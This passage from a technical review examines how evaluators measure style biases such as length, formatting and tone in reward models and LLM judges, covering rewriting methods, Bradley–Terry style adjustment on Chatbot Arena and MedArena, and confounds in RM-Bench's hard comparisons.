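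Even the guided edits can make unwanted changes. In one example, the behavior was inviting the user to say which kind of wave they meant. Adding the invitation raised the score by 2.5 points, while removing it from the other answer lowered that answer's score by only 0.3. To make room for the invitation, the rewriter had also deleted an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon, and that deletion probably accounts for some of the 2.5 points.

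Requiring an explanation to pass both the adding test and the removing test offers some of the same protection as a double rewrite. If the rewriter's polish raises every score, it makes the adding test easier to pass but the removing test harder. In most of the settings He and colleagues report, adding succeeded somewhat more often than removing. For one reward model and their best explainer, adding succeeded 65% of the time and removing 59%, and 48% of the explanations passed both tests. The requirement has the same weakness as RATE. If the rewriter adds facts when it lengthens an answer and deletes them when it shortens one, "is longer" will pass both tests even if the reward model's score depends only on facts.

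### From scores to verdicts

The method also applies to LLM judges. The evaluator gives the judge the two rewrites side by side and counts its verdicts. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the method for both reward models and judges. The method is also cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

The proof does not carry over so easily to verdicts, because it relies on adding scores, and a verdict records only which answer won. Suppose length adds exactly 0.1 points in every pair, while the rewriter's random errors shift the difference by +0.3 in half of the pairs and −0.3 in the other half. The differences are then +0.4 and −0.2, which average to the correct 0.1. But a judge that picks the higher-scoring answer will choose the long one in only half of the pairs, whereas with perfect rewrites it would choose the long one in all of them. Random errors that cancel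 out in an average score can therefore hide a consistent preference in a count of verdicts. The same applies to a reward model when the evaluator reports how often it prefers a feature instead of by how much.

### Other ways to allow for a bad rewriter

*Compared to What?* (2026) recommends a different baseline. It studies edits to prompts, such as changing a patient's gender in a medical question, and compares each edit's effect on the model's output with the effect of a harmless rewording. To test a judge the same way, an evaluator could have the rewriter paraphrase each answer at its original length. If lengthening raises the score by 0.30 and paraphrasing raises it by 0.25, most of the apparent effect of length comes from rewording. This method avoids the losses in the anxiety example because it doesn't need a second pass through the rewriter. But lengthening can add facts and paraphrasing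 doesn't, so the effect of any new facts would still be counted as an effect of length.

*VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of several judges, allows some errors to remain. It divides the difference in scores between two versions of an answer into the intended change in style, accidental changes in quality, other side effects of rewriting, and noise in the judge. Checks on the rewrites have to keep the accidental changes in quality and the other side effects small relative to the intended change in style. The method can't rely on errors cancelling, because it uses squares and products of the differences, in which positive and negative errors both count.

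For length, the most useful addition would be an estimate of how much each added fact raises a reward model's score. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) train reward models on pairs that differ in length but have similar content, and on pairs that differ in content but have similar length. An evaluator could use the second kind to make this estimate, count the facts that the rewriter adds and drops, and subtract their net effect from the double-rewrite estimate. The correction would be only as accurate as the count, but it would address b₁ − b₀, which a second rewrite leaves in place.

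## Can evaluators do without rewriting?

Evaluators can avoid the rewriter's errors by using answers that models have already given to real users. They can select pairs that happen to differ in the feature being tested, or they can take ordinary pairs, record how the answers differ in style, and estimate statistically how much each difference affected the verdicts. Both methods use natural text, but independently written answers also differ in content.

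### Selecting pairs that already exist

For *BiasReducer*, Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict, a set of 1,000 style-conflict pairs, from about 140,000 votes on Chatbot Arena. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes these votes, which date from April to July 2025. Each record contains one user's judgment of two models' answers, along with token and markdown counts.

Liu and colleagues started with English conversations that had a single question, no code and a clear winner. From these they kept the pairs in which the shorter answer won and the other answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much markdown. A plain paragraph of 100 words that beat one of 130 words would qualify, so the rule is mainly about length. It ignores tone, confidence and flattery.

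Different models wrote the two answers in a natural pair, so the answers may differ in almost any way besides length. The longer answer may have lost because it contained an error, misread the question, or declined part of the request. A reward model that prefers it may be biased toward length, or it may have failed to detect the flaw. A natural pair lacks the unedited version that JudgeBiasBench's pairs have for telling these explanations apart.

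The table shows how often five reward models agreed with the human vote, before and after Liu and colleagues corrected them for bias:

| Reward model | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9% | 39.7% |
| GRM-3B | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.3% | 56.1% |
| InternLM2-7B | 50.7% | 69.6% |
| GRM-8B | 34.1% | 45.2% |

Four of the original models score below the 50% expected from guessing, but the selection rule exaggerates the problem because it depends on the vote itself. In an invented example, 60% of users would prefer the longer answer in each of 1,000 pairs, and one random user votes on each pair. About 400 votes go to the shorter answer, and the rule keeps only those pairs. A reward model that always picked the answer most users prefer would get all of them wrong. Collecting several new votes on the selected pairs would show how many of the original votes reflect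 a preference that other people share.

The shorter answer is also always the correct choice, so a program that picked it every time would score 100%. Any correction that makes a reward model dislike length will therefore raise its score, even if the model judges no better. This matters for BiasReducer, which works on the last step of a reward model. In that step, the model computes the score as w · h + b, where h is a list of numbers representing the answer, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. For each of seven attributes, such as length or confidence, BiasReducer estimates a direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute increases. It then changes the weights to

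w′ = w − λ (w · C / C · C) C

Multiplying both sides by C gives w′ · C = (1 − λ)(w · C). The product w · C measures how strongly the score varies with the model's internal signal for the attribute. At λ = 1 that relationship disappears, and above 1 it reverses.

For Qwen3-1.7B on Arena-StyleConflict, BiasReducer ranked length as the most important attribute and used λ = 1.5, which reverses the relationship at half its original strength. In a simpler, one-edit version, the neutral setting (λ = 1) raised accuracy from 22.9% to 26.9%, while the stronger setting the method chose raised it to 39.3%, so most of the improvement came from going past neutrality. A bias against attractive style would likewise raise scores on the paper's other two benchmarks, JudgeBiasBench and the hard setting of RM-Bench.

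Other results suggest that the correction did not go badly wrong. Liu and colleagues allowed each correction to lower accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by at most two percentage points. They also trained two small chatbots, each once with the original Mistral-7B and once with the corrected version. With the corrected version, one chatbot's answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. The other chatbot's answers also became shorter, with almost no change in rated quality. These ratings cover only 100 prompts, and Claude was told not to reward length or formatting. Arena-StyleConflict would test more directly for a penalty on length if it also included pairs that the longer answer had won.

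### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

The second approach keeps all the votes, whichever answer won. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each chatbot m has a skill β and the difference in skill determines the odds of winning. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that ran the site added four terms for style:

log [P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

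The z's measure how much answer A exceeds answer B in length, headers, lists and bold text, and each γ is the weight of one of these features. A computer finds the skills and weights that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards rank models by the skills, while researchers studying voter bias look mainly at the weights.

Each z starts as a relative difference, (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the amounts of the feature in the two answers. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then puts the features on a common scale so that their weights are comparable.

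Suppose answer A has three times as much of everything as answer B, so every relative difference is 0.5, and the rescaling turns 0.5 into 1. The weights in the table are LMSYS's estimates.

| Feature | Answer A | Answer B | z | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 600 | 200 | 1 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| Headers | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| List items | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
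| Bold phrases | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Total | | | | | 0.323 |

If A's skill is 0.2 lower than B's, the log-odds are −0.2 + 0.323 = 0.123, and A wins 53% of such votes. With equal styles, the log-odds would be −0.2 and A would win 45%. Adjusting for style would therefore move B ahead of A in the ranking.

The adjustment changed the 2024 leaderboard considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. In the published tables, Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th overall and rose only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts, although LMSYS lists it among the models that rose substantially.

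Length-controlled AlpacaEval, also from 2024, had already applied a similar adjustment to an LLM judge's verdicts. It estimates what a chatbot's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference answers, whereas AdapAlpaca compares the chatbot's answers with references of similar length. LMSYS explains that AlpacaEval measures length differently, dividing the difference in tokens by its standard deviation and then applying tanh, which levels off. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96, and three as 0.995, so the correction increases little once answers are already very long.

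### Votes from doctors

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MedArena*, used the same method with clinicians, who asked their own medical questions and chose between answers from two randomly selected chatbots. By November 2025 the site had collected 1,571 votes on 12 chatbots. These are the style weights, with a fifth term for whether an answer cites sources:

| Feature | Weight | 95% confidence interval |
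|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 |
| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 |

The weight for bold text is large enough that, between two equally skilled chatbots, an answer with one standard deviation more bold would win about 65% of the time. The negative weight for lists applies to answers with the same amount of bold, so it doesn't necessarily mean that doctors dislike lists. An answer with one standard deviation more of both would still gain 0.232.

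The way MedArena counts lists makes this weight even harder to interpret. MedArena counts hyphens and asterisks followed by a space, so it misses numbered lists, which is the format of both answers in the paper's example about flu symptoms. Taken literally, the rule also counts the closing asterisks of a bold phrase as a list item whenever a space follows, so some of the apparent effect of lists may come from bold text.

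Wu and colleagues conclude that length does not contribute meaningfully once the model includes the other features. The preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804, but the weight for length was not statistically significant. But its confidence interval includes 0.249, the weight LMSYS found on Chatbot Arena. If the two scales are comparable, MedArena has too few votes to distinguish between no effect and an effect as large as the one on Chatbot Arena.

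Adjusting for style moved Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from first to third and Gemini 2.5 Pro from second to first. But the ratings with and without the adjustment had a correlation of 0.96, and Wu and colleagues regard the ranking as stable. The changes at the top may also be noise. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking went from 20 points above GPT-4o to 17 points below it, but the margin of error on each rating is roughly 30 to 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the most, rising from 882 to 932, but remained near the bottom.

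Voters can strongly prefer bold text without changing how chatbots rank. If every chatbot uses about the same amount of bold on average, the preference affects individual votes without favoring any one chatbot. Someone testing whether doctors or judges have a bias should therefore look at the weights rather than the ranking.

### What the Arena leaderboard does now

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, still adjusts for style. According to its *FAQ*, it uses the Bradley–Terry model partly because such adjustments are easy to add. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes how the company's own leaderboard also controls for style.

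In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the leaderboard for chatbots with web search would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, without the style adjustment, because style affected votes differently there. This suggests that a style weight estimated from ordinary chat can't simply be reused for another task, even on the same site.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. It found that these votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. It added a term to correct for each bias. If the site assigns sides at random, correcting for position does not remove real differences in quality, because being on the left does not make an answer better. Correcting for length could remove such differences, because a longer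 answer may contain more.

### Features left out of the model

A statistical adjustment can separate only the features that have been measured. When LMSYS adjusted for markdown but not length, the weight for lists was 0.111. Adding length reduced it to 0.031. Most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contained them, or for whatever else came with the extra length.

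The choice of features to adjust for can also change the ranking. Claude 3 Opus, 16th without any adjustment, would rank 14th with an adjustment for length alone, 8th for markdown alone, and 10th for both.

In 2025 the site tested two more features, emoji and tone, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of each conversation's answers. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking once it controlled for these features, while Claude 3.7 rose. The earlier style-controlled ranking had therefore still rewarded some chatbots for tone and emoji.

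Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them. A single weight for negative tone averages these requests with others where the same tone would be rude, so it reflects the mix of prompts on the site and can't show whether voters reward a tone only where it is appropriate.

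### Removing quality along with style

It isn't a problem in itself if better chatbots write longer answers, because the model gives each chatbot its own skill term. The estimate of the length weight relies on how each chatbot's answers vary in length from one vote to the next. If every chatbot always wrote at one fixed length ℓ, and z were simply ℓ_A − ℓ_B, the log-odds would be

(β_A − β_B) + γ(ℓ_A − ℓ_B) = (β_A + γℓ_A) − (β_B + γℓ_B)

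If a chatbot's answers were always the same length, no number of votes could separate its skill from the advantage of that length. Real chatbots vary the length of their answers, but often for a good reason. LMSYS gives the example of a chatbot that writes out its reasoning on a hard question, which can make the answer both longer and better. The regression then attributes the benefit of the reasoning to length.

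Suppose that one unit of length adds γ to the log-odds of winning a vote by itself, and that it usually comes with extra information worth κ. If the model has no term for information, its estimated weight for length will be approximately γ + κ. For example, if we invent values of 0.05 for γ and 0.20 for κ, the estimate is 0.25. A chatbot that always writes one unit more than an otherwise equal rival then wins 56% of the votes, and it should win 55% if judged only on what its answers contain. The adjusted ranking treats the two chatbots as equal, because it removes the 0.20 advantage from information along with the 0.05 from length itself.

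The same problem affects estimates of bias. *POLYRATING* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) estimated how six features affect people's votes on Chatbot Arena and LLM judges' verdicts on WildBench, another collection of user requests. The table shows the average effect of each feature in rating points. For comparison, 50 points separated the first and tenth chatbots on the leaderboard at the time.

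| Feature | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 40.8 | 48.5 |
| Position | 2.7 | 37.5 |
| Formality | −15.2 | −4.3 |
| Positive sentiment | 7.9 | 0.4 |
| Repetitiveness | −4.6 | 9.1 |
| Readability | 10.8 | −3.9 |

LLM judges give length a weight of 252, compared with 131 for people. The average effects of length are still similar because they also depend on how much the answers differ in length, and the answers on WildBench differed less than those on Chatbot Arena. With the length differences found on Chatbot Arena, the effect for the LLM judges would have been about 79 points instead of 48.5.

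Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that people prefer readable text and LLM judges prefer denser text. This may be true, but the two groups judged different answers to different requests. WildBench may have more questions for which a good answer is dense. The apparent preference for repetition may have a similar explanation, because technical answers tend to reuse the same terms. Having the LLM judges evaluate the Chatbot Arena pairs would make the comparison much stronger.

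### Compared with rewriting

Both alternatives test judges on the kind of text they normally receive, and can lead to different conclusions than tests on rewrites. For example, the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested seemed to dislike length in rewritten math solutions but not in ordinary answers. A test based only on rewrites could therefore have led an evaluator to correct the models in the wrong direction.

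The alternatives also have practical limits. Selection works only for combinations that occur naturally, so it suits style-conflict pairs better than equal-content pairs. Adjustment can use nearly every pair, but it needs many verdicts and a reliable way to measure each feature. Length is easy to measure by counting tokens, but measuring flattery or vagueness usually requires another language model, which makes its own errors.

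The main disadvantage of doing without rewriting is weaker control over content. A rewriter starts from one answer and can at least try to preserve what it says. Selection has no such starting point, and adjustment corrects only for the differences that someone thought to measure.

Using both approaches is a useful check, but they can err in the same direction. Rewriters tend to add facts when they lengthen an answer, and naturally longer answers also tend to contain more facts. With either method, a preference for information can therefore look like a preference for length, and an evaluator who got the same result from both might become too confident in it. Adding a count of relevant facts or a separate measure of correctness to the regression would help, if evaluators could measure these reliably. LMSYS also proposed randomized trials, but randomization alone would not separate length from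 content.

BiasReducer uses pairs of natural text to estimate how an attribute is usually represented inside the reward model, and rewritten text to determine which direction corresponds to more of it. It also reserves one internal signal for changes that its rewrites have in common, to keep the rewriter's habitual changes from being counted as length or confidence. Removing this signal reduced the average gain on Arena-StyleConflict from 18.0 to 15.3 points, although two of the five reward models did better without it. The signal can capture general polish, but it is less likely to capture facts that the rewriter adds only when it makes an answer longer.

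## What do benchmark scores mean when the pairs are confounded?

A benchmark combines hundreds of pairs into one score, which people use to choose a reward model or to show that they have removed a bias. If the pairs share a confound, the score reflects that confound too. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides enough information about its pairs to trace one such confound from their construction to the results.

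### Nine comparisons for every prompt

RM-Bench tests reward models on chat, math, code and safety. For chat, GPT-4o answered factual questions and wrote a version of each answer with an error inserted. People checked that the original answers were correct and the altered ones were wrong. For math and code, RM-Bench sampled several solutions from GPT-4o and automatically identified a correct one and an incorrect one.

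In 284 of the 441 safety pairs, GPT-4o correctly refuses a harmful request, and an uncensored Llama model writes the harmful answer. In the other 157, the request sounds harmful but isn't, so the correct response is the helpful answer rather than the refusal.

GPT-4o's answers usually contain markdown. To vary the style, Liu, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the markdown without altering the content, then summarize the resulting plain version. Each prompt therefore has three correct and three wrong answers, and the benchmark compares every correct answer with every wrong one. The numbers in parentheses are average lengths in tokens for chat:

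| | Wrong, concise (40) | Wrong, plain (406) | Wrong, markdown (489) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise (40) | normal | hard | hard |
| Correct, plain (351) | easy | normal | hard |
| Correct, markdown (423) | easy | easy | normal |

Normal accuracy is how often the reward model scores the correct answer higher when both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy is how often it does so when the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy is how often it does so when the wrong answer does. The overall score is the average of the three. A program that always chose the more elaborate answer would get 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones.

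### Scores from 2024 and 2026

The leading reward model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1% accuracy. It scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. Liu, Yao and colleagues concluded that many reward models respond more to style than to substance.

Two papers from 2026 report newer scores. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) changed how a reward model condenses an answer into one number, and the best version averaged 71.1%, with a hard accuracy of 43.0%. In September 2026, *BiasReducer* reported hard accuracies between 54.1% and 66.9% for five corrected reward models. Both papers applied their methods to models with at most 8 billion parameters, so these scores don't show the best that current reward models can do.

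The 66.9% also can't be compared directly with the 46.6% from 2024, because the two papers report different hard accuracies for the same models. The uncorrected RM-Mistral-7B scores 34.9% in RM-Bench and 44.6% in *BiasReducer*, and InternLM2-7B scores 45.1% in RM-Bench and 58.3% in *BiasReducer*. The two papers may have averaged differently. RM-Bench gives its four subjects equal weight, while an average over prompts would count math and safety more heavily. The discrepancy is about as large as many of the improvements that researchers report.

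### What hard accuracy mixes

A hard comparison combines two things that a reward model might get wrong. When the correct answer is concise and the wrong one is detailed, the difference between their scores is

R(correct, concise) − R(wrong, detailed) = [R(correct, concise) − R(wrong, concise)] − [R(wrong, detailed) − R(wrong, concise)]

The first bracket measures how well the reward model distinguishes right from wrong answers when both are concise. The second is the extra score the wrong answer gets for being detailed.

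In one RM-Bench example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement". When the wrong sentence also mentioned the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, it scored 4.66. The correct term added only 0.01 points and the extra detail added 0.19, so the wrong answer won by 0.18. If the correct term had added 0.3 points, the correct answer would still have won. The failure is therefore due partly to the model's poor judgment of the physics and only partly to its preference for the longer sentence.

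The bonus for detail also mixes style with information. In another version of this example, the concise correct answer says only that the cat is part of a thought experiment about superposition and is both alive and dead until observed. The wrong answer in markdown also says who devised the experiment and when, and describes the box, the radioactive atom and the poison. These details are true and relevant. A reward model that prefers this answer may do so because of the extra information rather than the style, and hard accuracy can't distinguish between the two.

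Two of the three hard comparisons involve a summary. The third sets a plain correct answer against a wrong one in markdown, and should differ only in formatting and correctness. But the plain versions lost more than formatting, as the average lengths of the correct answers show:

| Subject | Concise | Plain | Markdown | Concise as a share of plain | Plain as a share of markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
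| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 | 11% | 83% |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 | 15% | 45% |
| Math | 319 | 500 | 720 | 64% | 69% |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 | 80% | 95% |

Asterisks and number signs can't make up more than half the length of a safety answer. In the Schrödinger example, the plain correct version no longer mentions the box, the atom or the poison, although GPT-4o had instructions not to change the content. In chat, the wrong answers are also about 16% longer than the correct ones in both detailed styles, so even some of the normal comparisons have a small length confound.

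The chat lengths are slightly uncertain because RM-Bench reports 183 chat prompts in the text but 129 beside the lengths. The published accuracies are consistent with 183, so the lengths may describe a smaller set.

### Does accuracy follow the length of the summary?

If lost information causes many of the failures, reward models should lose the most accuracy on hard comparisons in chat, where summaries keep 11% of the length, and less in math and code. Liu, Yao and colleagues do not compare the domains this way, but their published scores allow a rough check.

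For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy falls by 46 percentage points between the normal and hard comparisons in chat (from 80.0% to 33.9%) and by 38 points in math (from 65.9% to 28.4%). In code, the overall averages imply a fall of 22 to 29 points. The 20 reward models with the highest overall scores fall by an average of 43.5 points in chat and 18.8 in math, and every one of them falls more in chat. The same is true when the accuracies are converted to log-odds, so the pattern isn't just due to percentages being limited to between 0 and 100.

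InternLM2-20B's accuracy in math barely changes, from 68.2% on normal comparisons to 67.4% on hard ones, but in chat it falls from 73.4% to 23.7%. A reader who saw the results for only one subject would wrongly conclude that the model ignores style (from math) or that style dominates its scores (from chat).

This pattern fits a preference for information, but it also fits a preference for length, because the length difference is largest in chat too. The pattern does show that the strength of the test depends on how much the summaries cut.

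Safety is an exception. Its summaries keep only 15% of the length, yet the Skywork model still gets about 93% of the hard comparisons right. Refusing a request and complying with it are so different that a bonus for detail rarely changes the result. Hard accuracy also depends on how easy it is to tell the right answer from the wrong one. This explains why the Skywork model does worse in math than in chat, even though the math summaries keep more of the length.

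### Should a detailed wrong answer always lose?

Liu, Yao and colleagues argue that a good reward model should reject a factually incorrect answer regardless of its style. On this view, the hard comparisons are valid style-conflict pairs, because adding detail to a wrong answer does not make it correct.

This defense is convincing for math and code. In one code example, a function should round halves away from zero, but the wrong version uses Python's built-in rounding, which doesn't do that. A longer explanation doesn't make the function work. The detailed wrong answer is worse than the concise one because it adds the false claim that Python's rounding meets the requirement.

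In chat, one error may matter less. To show GPT-4o how to insert errors, the researchers used examples such as a list of web browsers that includes two operating systems, CentOS and Ubuntu. A reader might still learn more from a long list with two wrong entries than from a correct answer that names only a couple of browsers. Whether the wrong answer is worse depends on how serious the error is and how much the correct answer leaves out. The people who checked the chat answers verified that one was correct and the other contained an error, but this doesn't show that a 40-token correct answer is better than a 406-token answer with one mistake. Asking people to choose between the two would settle the question.

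So the defense is weakest in chat, where the difference in length is greatest. Even where it succeeds, it justifies the label on the pair but doesn't explain why a reward model gets the pair wrong. A low hard accuracy in math shows that the model often scores wrong solutions above correct ones when the wrong ones are more detailed, which is a good reason not to train a chatbot with that model. But the score doesn't show whether the cause is markdown, length, information or poor math.

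Anyone with the reward model's raw scores could measure its preference for style more directly by comparing the markdown and plain versions of the same correct answer, after checking that their content matches. Reporting all nine cells of the matrix would also help, because the comparison between a plain correct answer and a wrong one in markdown doesn't involve a summary.

### Which reward model is best?

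The choice of score can change the ranking completely. The table shows four reward models from 2024. The last two are chatbots trained with DPO, which can serve as reward models because the training implicitly gives every answer a score.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
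| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B, trained on HH-RLHF | 53.6 | 63.0 | 69.6 | 62.1 |

The Tülu model ranks 21st by average but has the highest hard accuracy of any model in the 2024 results. In math, it gets 64.7% of the hard comparisons right, 50.6% of the normal ones, and 38.0% of the easy ones. Its normal score is about the same as guessing, so it can't tell a correct solution from an incorrect one of the same style. It does better on the hard comparisons because it tends to prefer the less elaborate solution, which is always the correct one there. Its high hard accuracy therefore doesn't mean that it is the best at ignoring style.

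The average avoids rewarding a preference in either direction, but it can hide large changes from someone using it to choose a reward model. When Miao and colleagues applied their method to the small model Phi-3.5-mini, the average rose from 58.0% to 59.8%. Easy accuracy rose by 13.1 points and normal accuracy by 5.8, while hard accuracy fell from 34.7% to 21.1%. The new version was better at finding errors in answers of the same style, but much more likely to choose a wrong answer because that answer was more elaborate.

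### Has a "debiased" reward model lost its bias?

Higher hard accuracy is weak evidence that a method has removed a bias. If the method only reduces the bonus for detail, hard accuracy should rise, easy accuracy should fall and normal accuracy should stay about the same. If the reward model becomes better at finding errors, all three should rise. Reporting all three helps distinguish these effects.

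OffsetBias, the attempt to correct FsfairX that Reber and colleagues reassessed, shows a different pattern in each subject:

| Subject and reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, FsfairX | 93.3 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
| Chat, OffsetBias | 94.0 | 80.7 | 39.3 |
| Math, FsfairX | 82.7 | 65.3 | 41.8 |
| Math, OffsetBias | 73.1 | 64.2 | 48.3 |

In math, hard accuracy rose by 6.5 points and easy accuracy fell by 9.6, so the main change was a weaker preference for elaborate solutions. In chat, hard accuracy rose by 20.8 points, but normal accuracy also rose by 8.6, so at least some of the gain comes from better detection of errors rather than reduced bias.

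*BiasReducer* reports only the hard comparisons from RM-Bench in its main results. Average hard accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, but some of that gain could come from the same overcorrection that seemed to help on Arena-StyleConflict. Readers would need the easy accuracies to check this.

### Training on the pairs

Training a reward model only on hard comparisons could teach it to treat an elaborate style as a sign of a wrong answer, as probably happened to the judge that Zhou and colleagues trained. Since the concise versions are summaries, the reward model could also learn to penalize useful information. Training on all nine comparisons would avoid the style shortcut, because each style appears in correct answers as often as in wrong ones. It would not restore content that the rewriter lost or resolve labels that people would dispute.

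Training on constructed pairs may also help less than expected. *BiasReducer* fine-tuned the five reward models on a mixture of rewritten pairs and ordinary ones. Average hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose by only 2.0 points, with changes for individual models ranging from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 7.1. The result doesn't show whether the rewrites limited the gain, but it is a reason to test such training on natural answers before relying on it.

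### Do judges' preferences track anything else?

Outside evidence can help show whether a score measures something useful. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) compares benchmarks based on preferences with benchmarks whose questions have known answers. It also introduces SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with about 152,000 data points. The paper concludes that LLM judges' preferences do not correlate with these concrete measures of alignment.

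A preliminary comparison of eight leading chatbots gives a less absolute picture. LiveBench and HELM use questions with known answers, while Arena-Hard-Auto uses an LLM judge and Chatbot Arena uses human votes:

| Benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.51 |
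| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.40 |

The judge's preferences correlated weakly to moderately with the known-answer tests, and eight chatbots are too few to estimate these correlations well. The 95% confidence interval for the last one runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.9. Human votes also correlated only moderately with those tests. Some of the disagreement between the judge and the tests may therefore arise because people want more from a chatbot than correct answers to fixed questions, not because the judge is biased.

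Feuer and colleagues also asked judges for separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the chatbots, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. But the same judge gave all the scores at once, so it may have decided which answer was better and then rated that answer's style more highly. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that style determines the verdict than it appears.

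They then altered one chatbot's answers and measured how much its score fell. Making the answers sarcastic reduced the score by 96%, compressing them reduced it by 63%, and changing one important fact in each reduced it by 13%. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges penalize unusual style much more than factual errors.

This experiment has the same kind of confound as RM-Bench. GPT-4o-mini wrote the concise versions under instructions to compress each answer as much as possible without removing any factual claims. These aims can conflict, and if the model dropped useful information, some of the 63% loss was justified. The changes also differ greatly in size, since sarcasm can affect every sentence while a single changed fact leaves most of the answer intact. Comparing 63% with 13% therefore doesn't show how a judge weighs brevity against truth. Human ratings of the same altered answers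 would provide a baseline for judging each loss.

The correlations with SOS-Bench provide little evidence about whether constructed pairs are valid. They concern ordinary answers from different chatbots, and a judge unaffected by style could still disagree with a test of world knowledge. The correlations do show why agreement between two preference benchmarks is weak support for either one. Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena agree fairly well, but both could reward the same style.

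Liu, Yao and colleagues took four reward models, each of which had been used to train a chatbot, and compared their RM-Bench scores with the chatbots' results in math, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07) for RM-Bench and 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. With only four reward models, the difference between these correlations could easily be due to chance.

In a similar check, reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat produced chatbots whose scores depended less on style. Three of the four reward models had hard accuracies between 13% and 20%, and the fourth had 53%, so this result depends heavily on the fourth. A reward model that simply penalized detail could also produce this result.

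### A ceiling that looks like a bias

Scoring can also create a false result that is harder to notice than Soumik's mix-up over which answer was longer. This can happen when judges score answers on a scale with a maximum and the evaluator compares the size of an effect in two groups.

In an invented example, a judge scores answers from 1 to 5, and a polite tone raises its opinion of every answer by 0.6 points. The English answers start close to the top of the scale, and the Hindi answers start lower:

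| Language | Opinion without the limit | Recorded scores | Recorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.8 → 5.4 | 4.8 → 5.0 | +0.2 |
| Hindi | 3.5 → 4.1 | 3.5 → 4.1 | +0.6 |

The evaluator would conclude that politeness influences the judge three times as much in Hindi as in English. The effect is the same in both languages, and the difference of 0.4 points comes entirely from the limit. A larger sample would only make the false difference look more certain.

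Statisticians call this calculation difference-in-differences, and its problems with limited scales are well known. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (Yamauchi, 2020) points out that the difference between two ratings on an ordered scale isn't well defined, because the step from 4 to 5 may not mean the same as the step from 3 to 4. *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) reviews alternatives for limited outcomes, such as Poisson models for outcomes that can't fall below zero.

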